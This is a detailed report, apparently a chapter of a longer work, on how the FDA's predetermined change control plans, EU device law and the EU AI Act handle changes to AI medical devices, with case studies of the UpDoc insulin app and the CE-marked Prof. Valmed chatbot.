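When FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app, it also cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes the company may make later without applying again, along with the tests for those changes. Such a plan suits changes that the device maker designs itself, but it fits badly when a device depends on another company's general-purpose model, because that company decides when to update or retire the model.

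### Why FDA needed a rule for planned changes

The Congressional Research Service explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. The maker of a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the original application. Makers handle smaller changes themselves and document them in their quality system, the procedures they use to control design and production.

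Requiring a new 510(k) for each significant change is workable for a hip implant, which may keep the same design for years. Software companies often release updates every few weeks, and retraining an AI model on new data can slightly change its output for every scan. If each retraining needed a new 510(k), a company might leave a weaker version in hospitals because the improvement didn't justify the paperwork.

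FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. According to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress provided for them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change consistent with a plan FDA has authorized. The exemption covers only changes that the plan specifies (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The section isn't limited to AI, and *Indeterminate Change* (Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt, 2024) describes draft guidance that FDA published for medical devices in general. FDA finalized its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

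### The three parts of a plan

A plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). For example, the maker of the program described earlier, which looks for bleeding on head scans, might want it to accept scans from a second manufacturer's scanners.

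In the plan's description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states whether updates will be automatic or manual, whether every hospital will get the same ones, and how often it expects to make them.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change. For the new scanners, it would cover where the maker will get scans, how it will retrain the model, what accuracy the new version must reach, and how radiologists will learn about the update. The maker must keep the test scans separate from the training scans. If the new version misses its targets because of the planned change itself, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version.

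FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version. Otherwise, small losses could add up. If each version were allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower a program's sensitivity from 95 to 90 percent even though every version passed its test.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and then of all the changes together. For example, accepting images from new scanners and making the program more sensitive might each add a tolerable number of false alarms, but together they might produce more than radiologists can handle.

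Congress requires a device changed under a plan to keep its intended use and, if it has 510(k) clearance, to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA generally wants the indications to stay the same too, although a maker may plan to retrain a device for a particular group within the original patient population. A plan could let the head-scan program learn to read scans from new machines, but not to detect tumours.

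A manufacturer that departs from its change control plan risks selling a device that is legally adulterated and misbranded, which FDA can seize. Revising the plan generally requires a new submission.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, has already used its plan to retrain the software. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The maker also had to show that the update performed no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The maker owned the model, chose the new training data and decided when to release the result, which is the sort of change FDA had in mind in 2019.

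### How many devices have one

Few AI devices have predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. Use seems to be growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which FDA cleared in 2025. The same review found 170 devices of all kinds with plans, so most plans probably belong to devices without AI.

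*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues call the low use a missed opportunity and think there are barriers nobody has identified yet. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the low use, because companies with little experience of FDA also obtained plans. One plausible barrier is that a maker has to design and defend tests for changes it may never make, and if FDA isn't satisfied, the maker may have to withdraw the plan to get the device authorized.

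Hospitals can find out only part of what a plan contains. Public summaries for 72 percent of the 43 plans covered all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. No public summary in the radiology review described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or how far performance could drift before the maker would retrain the device.

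### What UpDoc may change

FDA's decision summary for UpDoc refers to six categories of change but numbers only five. The company's summary, which FDA published with the clearance letter, also has five, so "six" is probably a mistake or a leftover from an earlier draft.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target range for glucose before breakfast; number of readings in an average; highest dose a doctor can set; which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar |
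| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; dose ranges that follow updated guidelines |
| Dosing features | Counting carbohydrates before meals; sliding scales, which set a dose by the current glucose reading |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin; new layouts, colours and icons |
| Data input | Readings from Apple HealthKit or a new glucose monitor; tapping to log a dose |

Some of these changes would affect doses. Suppose a patient's last five readings before breakfast are 100, 110, 120, 140 and 145 mg/dL, and the doctor has told the software to add two units when the average exceeds 130. If the software averages the last three readings, it gets 135 and raises the dose from 20 units to 22. If UpDoc changed the software to average all five, it would get 123 and leave the dose at 20. The company describes this category as changes that don't alter the clinical decision logic, but they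 can change the dose even when the doctor's rule stays the same.

Carbohydrate counting is a bigger addition, but UpDoc's predicate, d-Nav, already offers it. The plan would therefore let UpDoc add a feature FDA has already accepted in a similar product.

Every change must pass all of UpDoc's automated software tests. The dosing logic must remain deterministic. Data from a new source must match what the patient would have typed in, with no unit conversion errors. For example, if a glucose meter reports 6.4 mmol/L, the software must record about 115 mg/dL. UpDoc must also tell patients and doctors what has changed, through the app, the doctors' portal and updated instructions.

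A 100 percent pass rate is a reasonable requirement for arithmetic, where each test has one right answer and the software gives the same answer every time, but it means less for conversation. A Spanish-speaking patient can describe feeling shaky in many ways, and a model could pass every test on a list of phrases and still miss one that isn't on it. As with the head scans, 300 representative phrases without a mistake would show only that the error rate was probably below 1 percent. It would take about 3,000 without a mistake to show that the rate was probably below 0.1 percent.

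FDA's summary puts new languages in the same category as colours and icons. It mentions Spanish for patient instructions and the app's interface, so the category may cover written text but not conversations with the app. If it does cover conversations, adding Spanish should get much more testing than adding an icon.

No category in either summary covers replacing the language model. The full plan isn't public and could contain more, but UpDoc says in its summary that it will evaluate any change outside the five categories to determine whether the change needs a new submission. UpDoc would therefore be the first to judge whether a new model could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Neither summary mentions a language model, so an outsider comparing the public documents before and after a switch might not notice it.

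### When another company changes the model

A company might sell a cleared app in which a model on another company's servers turns patients' words into entries, much as UpDoc's model probably does. The model's developer might adjust it without renaming it, or retire it and offer a successor, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The table compares this case with that of a device maker that retrains its own model.

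| Part of the plan | The device maker retrains its own model | The model developer changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The maker lists each change and how often it will happen | The maker knows neither what will change nor when |
| Protocol: data and retraining | The maker controls the data and the method | The developer controls both and may keep them secret |
| Protocol: performance tests | The maker runs them before release | The maker can still run them, if it hears of the change in time |
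| Protocol: release | The maker releases the update when it is ready | The developer chooses the date |
| Impact assessment | The maker assesses each change separately | The maker can assess only the new model as a whole |

The description of modifications is the most clearly inadequate part, because "the developer will improve the model at some point" isn't a specific change that anyone can test in advance. However, the model is only one part of a generative device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists others, including the prompts, the sources the device retrieves information from, and the guardrails that restrict its output. The device maker usually controls these parts and could include changes to them in a plan.

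A maker might try to get around the problem by listing the replacement itself as the change, with a plan that allows a switch to the developer's next model if that model passes a fixed set of tests. This has some basis in FDA's 2024 guidance, which says that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. However, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorized plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement". A replacement under tight conditions might still be acceptable.

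Replacing the underlying model under a predetermined change control plan seems defensible for a narrow app but hard to defend for an open-ended device, because tests can cover much more of the narrow app's behaviour. In an app like UpDoc's, the model probably has to produce only a few kinds of entry, so the maker could write thousands of test messages for those and check every result. For a device that discusses any symptom a patient raises, there is no comparable list of outputs to test, and a successor model might fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

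Unless a predetermined change control plan covers a replacement of the underlying model, the device maker needs a new 510(k) if the new model could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. FDA told UpDoc in its clearance letter that failing to submit one would make the device adulterated and misbranded. A maker could therefore be selling an illegal product because of an update it didn't know about. FDA might not penalize a company in that position, but the maker would still be responsible for the device.

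When a developer retires a model, the device maker gets notice but may not have enough time to replace it. FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc. If the developer gave 90 days' notice and FDA took as long to review the successor, the maker would have five days to test the new model and write the application. If it needed longer, it would have to switch the app off or change models without authorization.

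### Fixed versions, notice and repeated tests

The simplest protection against updates to the underlying model is version pinning, in which the model's developer agrees to keep serving the exact version that the device maker tested. Innolitics tells device makers to negotiate this now, along with notice of changes.

Fixing the model version prevents silent updates to the model but may not prevent other changes that affect the device. According to Hall Render, a third-party model can influence which requests a device refuses and how it formats answers, and the model developer's content policies also affect the device. If the developer added a filter against discussing drug doses, an insulin app might stop telling patients how much to take, even though the model's weights were unchanged. Fixing the version also preserves its faults, and a device maker might keep using an old model to avoid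 a new submission even though a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

A device maker that relies on a fixed model version loses it when the developer retires that version, unless the maker has its own copy. Aidoc doesn't have this problem because it owns the model behind its CT products. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can also keep its version, but it has to host and secure the model, and it can only use models whose developers release the weights.

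Contracts can give a device maker time to prepare for a change to the underlying model. Hall Render suggests that companies review the terms on versions, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. A notice period would be most useful if it exceeded the time the maker needs to test the successor model and get it through FDA, and if the maker could use the successor during that time. A small device company may have little power to demand such terms from a developer with millions of other customers. Even a developer that gives long notice may not say what it changed in training.

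Device makers can also repeat their original tests. FDA's 2026 discussion paper describes using the pre-authorization evaluation as a baseline, so a maker that modifies its device would test the same abilities again. Innolitics says it asked FDA in October 2024 whether a nightly performance test would be enough to detect unexpected changes to a cloud company's model.

A nightly test is good at detecting a change of model, since a new model will probably word many answers differently at once. Proving that the new model is as safe as the old one is harder. Suppose the maker has 500 test messages and requires the app to record at least 485 correctly. The old model gets 490 right and the new one gets 492, so both pass. But if the old model's ten errors were misread mealtimes and the new model's eight were all missed signs of low blood sugar, the new version is more dangerous despite its better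 score.

The maker could set a separate threshold for symptoms, but each threshold would then rest on fewer cases. If only 30 of the 500 messages mention low blood sugar, a perfect score on them rules out only error rates above about 10 percent. A useful set of repeated tests would therefore need far more cases that test for dangerous mistakes than a typical sample of patients provides.

The test messages also need to stay private. Innolitics warned in 2024 that a foundation model's training data may include public benchmarks, in which case a successor could score well because the answers were in its training data. Patients may use a silently updated model for up to a day before a nightly test detects the change, so nightly testing can limit the harm but can't replace testing before the switch. Of the three remedies, a fixed version with a long notice period protects patients best, and repeated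 tests are most useful for checking that the developer is keeping to the agreement.

### What FDA asked in 2026

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices distinguishes changes that the device maker initiates from a model's continuing evolution and from updates by an outside developer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA is considering options ranging from documenting the change in the maker's quality system to requiring FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Change control plans are one possible tool, though the agency acknowledges that makers may find it difficult to specify generative AI changes fully in advance.

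In Question 24 of the paper, FDA asks how device makers should detect changes to outside models and judge whether those changes affect safety or effectiveness. It offers contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The device maker remains responsible because it has to evaluate the finished device, not the model alone. FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to that information in their own applications.

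Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that existing quality rules require a maker to verify a device again after release when its design changes, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks change control plans could help but FDA may also need to update the rules.

FDA states that the discussion paper doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October. FDA issued final guidance on change control plans five years and eight months after its 2019 discussion paper, and at the same pace, guidance on generative devices would arrive in 2032. FDA was authorizing change control plans long before that guidance existed, so it may first address the replacement of an outside model in a decision about one company's product.

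### Planned changes in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, need a new conformity assessment (the check a product must pass before sale) when they substantially modify the system. Under Article 43(4), a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

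That exception refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, so it would fit a device that keeps retraining on hospital data better than one whose maker switches to a new model once. The Act's definition of a substantial modification may provide another exemption, since it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. Either way, the provider has to know about the change beforehand, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be.

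EU device law has no direct equivalent of the predetermined change control plan. Under the MDR, manufacturers manage changes through their quality systems, with oversight from notified bodies. The EU guidance document MDCG 2020-3 explains which changes are significant, but only for older devices still sold under pre-MDR certificates. The AI Act's concept of a substantial modification differs from the guidance's concept of a significant change.

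A maker could therefore plan a change correctly under the AI Act and still have to take it to its notified body under the MDR. If the maker of the head-scan program sold it in both the United States and Europe, FDA's authorization of the plan would already allow it to supply the version for new scanners to American hospitals. European hospitals might have to wait while the notified body reviewed the same change.

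Britain has endorsed the American approach in principle. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint guiding principles for change control plans, under which a maker should clearly define the changes it anticipates and be able to verify them. The principles aren't binding, and like American law they don't solve the problem of a model supplied by another company. A maker that can't say what the next version of the model will contain can't clearly define the change under any of these systems.

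## Prof. Valmed: certifying a language model under EU device law

Prof. Valmed is a chatbot for doctors that a German startup of the same name sells by subscription. Like OpenEvidence, it answers questions about diagnosis and treatment and gives references. OpenEvidence probably avoids FDA review through the US exemption for clinical decision support. EU law has no such exemption, and in April 2025 Prof. Valmed became the first product built on a language model to get a CE mark as a class IIb device. Ventilators and infusion pumps are in the same class, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

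### What the company sells and who checked it

VDE, a German engineering association, advised the company on regulation. A testing centre that VDE founded with the state of Hesse wrote the software, according to VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025). The software uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it searches a library of medical sources for passages relevant to the question and the language model writes an answer from them. The library contains guidelines, clinical studies, regulators' documents and publications from medical societies, more than 2.5 million documents in all by the company's count.

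The company hasn't disclosed which language model Prof. Valmed uses. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026) cites public information that the chatbot is based on GPT-4, so the company probably depends on OpenAI for the model.

*Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a blog post by the competitor iatroX, summarizes the company's published instructions for use. The product's stated purpose is to give doctors and other medical staff recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring human diseases. Users must have medical training and must not base a decision solely on its answers. The company also warns that the product relies on a limited set of guidelines and that recommendations differ between countries.

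These limits restrict who may use the product and where its answers come from, but they exclude almost no area of medicine. When Kirschner and colleagues asked the chatbot 130 neurology questions, it refused to answer only three, all about diagnosing brain death. The researchers think the company may have built in those refusals for safety or to satisfy regulators.

VDE announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed but didn't name the body. Buyers can identify it from the four-digit number that a class IIb device must show beside its CE mark. Kirschner and colleagues report that the methods and results of the certification tests weren't public when they wrote. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Anyone can look up how many aortic dissections Aidoc's software missed in the test Aidoc submitted to FDA, but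 no equivalent figure is available for Prof. Valmed. VDE describes the testing as rigorous, but its own centre carried it out.

### Why a reference tool counts as a device

The company might have argued that Prof. Valmed is only a medical library with improved search. The main EU guidance on whether software counts as a medical device is MDCG 2019-11, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (Medical Device Coordination Group, 2025), which national regulators revised in June 2025. Sobande (2025) reports in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* that the revision made no substantive changes but explicitly brought AI into the guidance's scope.

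The Group accepts that "simple search", such as finding records that match a search term, is not a device function. But it doesn't count a search that uses natural language processing as simple if the search contributes to a medical purpose. It also treats software as a device if it combines general medical information with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. Unlike in the United States, this applies even if the user is a doctor who can check the sources. How much harm the software could do matters only later, when the maker works out the risk class.

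According to iatroX, the company's terms state that Prof. Valmed does not generate patient-specific recommendations and that its output is not medical advice. iatroX thinks this is consistent with the instructions for use, because supporting a trained doctor is different from advising a patient. That argument was easier to defend when doctors only typed in questions. In August 2026, T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026) advertised a version that works inside hospital and practice software and bases its recommendations on the patient's age, gender and medical history. Vera Roedel, the company's chief executive, said there that the product incorporates patient records "into every analysis".

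Under the MDR, promotional statements help define a device's intended purpose, so both Roedel's remark and the terms count. If the 2025 certificate covered only typed questions, the company would have had to assess the link to patient records as a change to the device, and perhaps submit the change to its notified body.

### Athlete's foot and meningitis under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A separate provision covers software that monitors bodily processes such as heart rate, and all other software is in class I.

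The Group reads the rule as asking what is reasonably likely to happen if the software's information is wrong. It offers a table, for illustration only, that also considers how directly the information leads to action:

| Patient's situation | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives clinical management | Information only informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
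| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

If a doctor asks Prof. Valmed which cream to use for athlete's foot, a wrong answer might leave the patient itching for a few more weeks. A product that answered only such questions would be in class IIa. But if a doctor asks which antibiotic to give a patient who probably has bacterial meningitis and is severely allergic to penicillin, following a wrong answer could kill the patient or cause hearing loss, which points to class III.

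The class applies to the whole product, not to each question. When several rules or sub-rules apply to a device, the maker must follow the strictest, so the most dangerous question within the intended purpose sets the class, even if nearly every real question is about something like athlete's foot. The Group allows a maker to divide software into modules with different classes, but that is hard when users type every question into the same box.

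The most likely reason Prof. Valmed is in class IIb rather than III is that a doctor is supposed to weigh its answer against other information. For critical situations, the Group's table puts software that drives management in class IIb and software that treats or diagnoses in class III. This reading is reasonable, but it fits the meningitis case less well, because a doctor who has to start treatment within the hour may simply give the drug the chatbot names. The Group also puts image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke in class III, even though a doctor is involved there too. Rule 11 itself mentions only the possible consequences of the decision, not how heavily the doctor relies on the software. The Group's guidance isn't legally binding, and only the EU Court of Justice could settle the question.

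If Prof. Valmed were in class III, its maker would normally need clinical studies of the device itself and would have to publish the summary that is now missing.

### Clinical evaluation without a single disease

The MDR requires manufacturers to support every medical claim with clinical evidence. They gather and assess that evidence in a clinical evaluation, which they must keep up to date after the device goes on sale. Under EU guidance, the evidence for software should show that its output has an accepted link to the medical condition, that the software produces that output reliably, and that the result is clinically useful in the intended patients.

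All of this is fairly easy to work out for a program that detects appendicitis on CT scans. Radiologists already know which signs indicate appendicitis, the maker can count how often the program finds them, and the patients are people with abdominal pain who need a scan. For Prof. Valmed, the accepted link would be the soundness of the guidelines in its library, and reliability would mean that its answers match them. But its clinical usefulness can't be measured in a single group of patients, because its intended purpose covers everyone with any disease. A 2026 essay, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, argues that regulators give too little guidance on how to evaluate such tools.

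The neurology study shows how much work a thorough test would take. Kirschner and colleagues used 130 questions on 13 topics, asked each one four times, and had two raters judge the answers. Doing the same for 30 specialties would take 3,900 questions and 15,600 answers. The estimated error rate for each specialty would still be imprecise. Kirschner and colleagues found nine wrong answers out of 130, which is consistent with a true error rate of about 4 to 13 percent, even if the questions were a fair sample of what neurologists ask.

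A manufacturer can make a broad purpose testable by defining it by task and source instead of by disease. "Support for clinical decisions" is too vague to test, because almost any answer supports some decision. The Group wants the purpose to describe every medical function without ambiguity, but it doesn't have to name one disease. A better version might be: "The software finds recommendations in a listed set of guidelines, reports them to doctors with the passage they come from, and declines to answer when no passage applies. It is for adults and not for emergencies."

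The maker could test this by drawing guidelines at random from the list, having specialists write questions from them, and counting how often the answers match the cited passages. It could also ask questions that the guidelines don't cover and count how often the software declines to answer. The list of guidelines gives the maker something definite to sample from, as the description of the patients does for the appendicitis program.

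This would still miss some errors. If a patient has pneumonia and kidney failure, the software might report the pneumonia guideline accurately and still give a dose that is dangerous for this patient. To claim more than accurate retrieval, a maker would also have to test cases like that.

### How it did in independent tests

In the neurology study, which used American guidelines, Prof. Valmed answered 76 percent of the questions correctly in June 2025. Another 15 percent of its answers were inaccurate and 7 percent were wrong, a category that included both dangerous and very incomplete answers. The system did about as well on patient cases as on factual questions.

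Kirschner and colleagues compared these results with earlier ones for 16 other models or configurations. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of them, none of which had been limited to vetted sources. Only a reasoning model from the search company Perplexity, which the researchers had restricted to two neurology websites, did significantly better than Prof. Valmed. Perplexity's basic model did about as well as Prof. Valmed under the same restriction. A curated library helps, but restricting a web search to a couple of good sites seems to help just as much, at least when the test comes from the society that runs those sites. The questions had been online before the test, so some models may have seen them in training.

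Results were similar in rheumatology. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the three chatbots on 60 case descriptions that included many rare diseases. OpenEvidence put the right diagnosis first in 21 cases, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 16 and Prof. Valmed in 14. None of the pairwise differences was statistically significant, but 60 cases are too few to detect small ones.

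The finding on citations is more worrying. Prof. Valmed often cited documents that seemed unrelated to the case, many of them drug information sheets, even though the researchers had selected all the sources users can choose from. OpenEvidence consistently cited relevant documents. Doctors need relevant citations to check an answer, and a retrieval test like the one above would have caught this problem.

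In the *Education Research* comparison, Prof. Valmed scored slightly higher than GPT-4o and a custom retrieval model on exam questions about multiple sclerosis, but the difference could have been due to chance. Prof. Valmed's answers in all three tests date from 2025, and both the product and its competitors have probably changed since.

### What the certificate is worth

In 2023 Stephen Gilbert, who studies medical device regulation at the Dresden University of Technology, and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that chatbots used in patient care are medical devices and need approval, but were too unreliable to get it. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a later review he co-wrote, said that chatbots claiming to give patients medical advice were probably on the EU market illegally. By 2025 Gilbert was also writing about how device rules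 hinder AI agents, which take on broader tasks than those rules were designed for.

Prof. Valmed shows that approval is possible, at least for a chatbot that answers from a fixed library and serves only professionals. Reliability is still a concern, since one in fourteen of its neurology answers was wrong after certification.

The opposite view is that certifying something this broad proves very little. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the CE mark shows that a product complies with the rules, not that it performs better. They add that certified products may fall behind because their makers can't switch to newer models as freely as uncertified competitors can. Kremer and colleagues agree that certification isn't mainly meant to maximize performance, but see its value in risk management and traceability.

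The sceptics seem to be right about accuracy. In neurology, Prof. Valmed beat uncertified models without vetted sources but did not clearly beat those with them, and in rheumatology it may have done slightly worse than its rivals. But device law has other purposes. The certificate means that a company is legally responsible for the product, has told doctors the product's limits, and has to deal with reports of serious incidents. A doctor in Munich who gets a dangerous answer from Prof. Valmed has a legal route for reporting it to the company and to the German authorities. OpenEvidence probably has no comparable duty to report harm. The weakest part of the EU system here is its secrecy. If the company published its test results, doctors could judge whether the tests covered the questions they ask.

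According to iatroX, devices that comply with the MDR can also go on sale in Britain until 30 June 2030, and in February 2026 the British regulator consulted on accepting CE-marked devices indefinitely. A British GP would still have to check that Prof. Valmed's answers matched British guidelines.

Few other language-model products have got this far. Tandem Health, which makes AI software for clinical documentation, announced a class IIa certificate in *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* and called its product the second based on a language model to reach class II. The product assigns codes to a patient's notes, a much narrower job than answering any question in medicine. The codes come from a fixed list, so a tester can mark each one right or wrong, much as with Aidoc's findings.

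### The proposal to change Rule 11

Device makers have complained about Rule 11 for years because it leaves so little software in class I, where no notified body is involved. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's capacity for innovation. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the MDR. It would tie a program's class more closely to how serious the patient's situation is, so more software could fall into the lower classes.

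Makers of narrow products for minor conditions would gain the most from this. An app that only advised on athlete's foot might not need a notified body. Prof. Valmed would probably gain little, because its intended purpose includes meningitis. To get a lower class, the company would have to exclude critical conditions from that purpose and stop the chatbot from answering questions about them.

The same proposal would move most of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices into device law. The European Parliament backed that move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, but many legislative steps remained, according to Medical Device Network. At the time, legal observers expected a final text between the summer of 2026 and 2027. The vote did not settle the wording of Rule 11, so a chatbot that answers questions about all of medicine must meet the current version until the Parliament and the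 member states adopt a new one.

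## The EU AI Act: separate duties for model developers and device makers

Under the MDR, Prof. Valmed's maker is responsible for the whole chatbot, including a language model that another company probably supplies. The supplier has no duties under device law. The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, gives both companies duties, with one set of rules for developers of general-purpose models and another for companies that sell AI systems, the finished products that people use.

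Suppose a company with 15 employees sells hospitals a diagnostic assistant. A doctor types in notes about a patient with chest pain, and the assistant lists the likely causes. The company wrote the software around the model, which runs on a large developer's servers. The developer's duties under the Act have applied since 2 August 2025. Most of the company's duties under the Act start on 2 August 2028, under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. Until then, the company mainly has to satisfy the MDR.

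### What the model developer owes

A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for developers of these models. A developer must document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

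Only the information for builders directly helps the chest-pain company. It must let the company understand what the model can and can't do and meet its own duties under the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence, with the weights and architecture public, don't have to write either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

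The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold, though the Commission is reviewing that number. Article 55 gives developers of these models further duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarizes. They must test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

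Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread through many products, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a model used in hundreds of medical products regularly mistook women's heart attacks for anxiety, the harm would probably not qualify, because a much weaker model could make the same mistake. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Neither article requires the developer to measure how well its model diagnoses chest pain, so the device maker has to do that.

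### Why the assistant is high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, such as the MDR, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The chest-pain assistant meets both conditions because it is itself a medical device and Rule 11 puts it in class IIa or above, which means a notified body must assess it.

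MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding paper by the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, is the main official account of how the Act and the device regulations fit together (MDCG, 2025). According to the paper, a class I device whose maker does its own assessment is not high-risk under Article 6(1), because no notified body is involved. For example, EU guidance puts an app that calculates a user's fertile days in class I, so the app isn't high-risk under Article 6(1) even if it uses AI.

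The Act therefore relies on device law to decide which medical products are dangerous enough for the stricter duties. High-risk status under the Act does not raise a device's class under the MDR. But if the EU loosened Rule 11 and a program dropped to class I, it would no longer need review by a notified body or be subject to the Act's high-risk duties.

If a hospital builds the same assistant for its own doctors and meets the in-house conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR, it needs no notified body. The assistant therefore isn't high-risk under the AI Act, even though a missed heart attack is just as dangerous for the hospital's patients. MDCG acknowledges that in-house tools carry risks and promises further guidance on them.

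A device can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes the triage of emergency patients. A maker whose device is high-risk only for that reason can generally assess it without a notified body.

### What the device maker owes

From August 2028 the chest-pain company will have to manage the assistant's risks throughout the product's life, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The company must use data that represent the intended patients and check the data for bias. The assistant must keep automatic logs, and doctors must be able to understand its limits and overrule it. The company must also meet requirements for accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale.

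The MDR already requires much of this in more general terms. It requires clinical data that fit the intended patients, but the Act adds an explicit duty to look for bias in the training and test data. If most of the company's test cases involved men, it would have to notice and correct that. MDCG thinks the main change in monitoring is that makers must watch, where relevant, for interactions with other AI systems. For example, the assistant might repeat a mistake in notes drafted by an AI scribe.

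The company's notified body checks the Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so the company doesn't need a second approval, and it keeps a single technical file. MDCG also says that a change planned in advance under Article 43(4) shouldn't count as a change to the certified device under the MDR. If notified bodies follow that advice, the two laws will differ less in how they treat devices that keep learning after sale.

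The company may have trouble finding a notified body that can assess its chest-pain assistant. The omnibus creates codes for different kinds of AI, and a notified body must apply for the code for each kind it wants to assess. One code covers generative systems, including those built on general-purpose models, so a body approved only for image-reading software would need another code for the assistant. Existing device bodies may assess high-risk AI for now if authorities have already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by late January 2028. Stephen Gilbert, the device-regulation researcher, told Medical Device Network that slow designation of notified bodies had been more of a bottleneck than a shortage of them.

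### When a hospital or company becomes the provider

The Act calls the company responsible for an AI system its provider. The chest-pain company is the assistant's provider because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. It probably doesn't become the provider of the general-purpose model, even if it trains the model further on cardiology records. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says further training makes a company a model's provider only in exceptional cases.

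Article 25 covers companies and hospitals that start from someone else's finished system. Suppose a hospital takes a general chatbot that its developer never sold for diagnosis, writes standing instructions for it to list the likely causes of chest pain, and offers the result to three neighbouring hospitals. The hospital has given the chatbot a new purpose that makes it high-risk, so the hospital becomes the provider and takes on all the duties described above. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

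A hospital that uses its tool only internally and meets the MDR's conditions may well be a provider, but under MDCG's reading of the in-house rule, its system is not high-risk under Article 6(1). This makes the warning from Mathes and colleagues about hospitals that run their own models less alarming.

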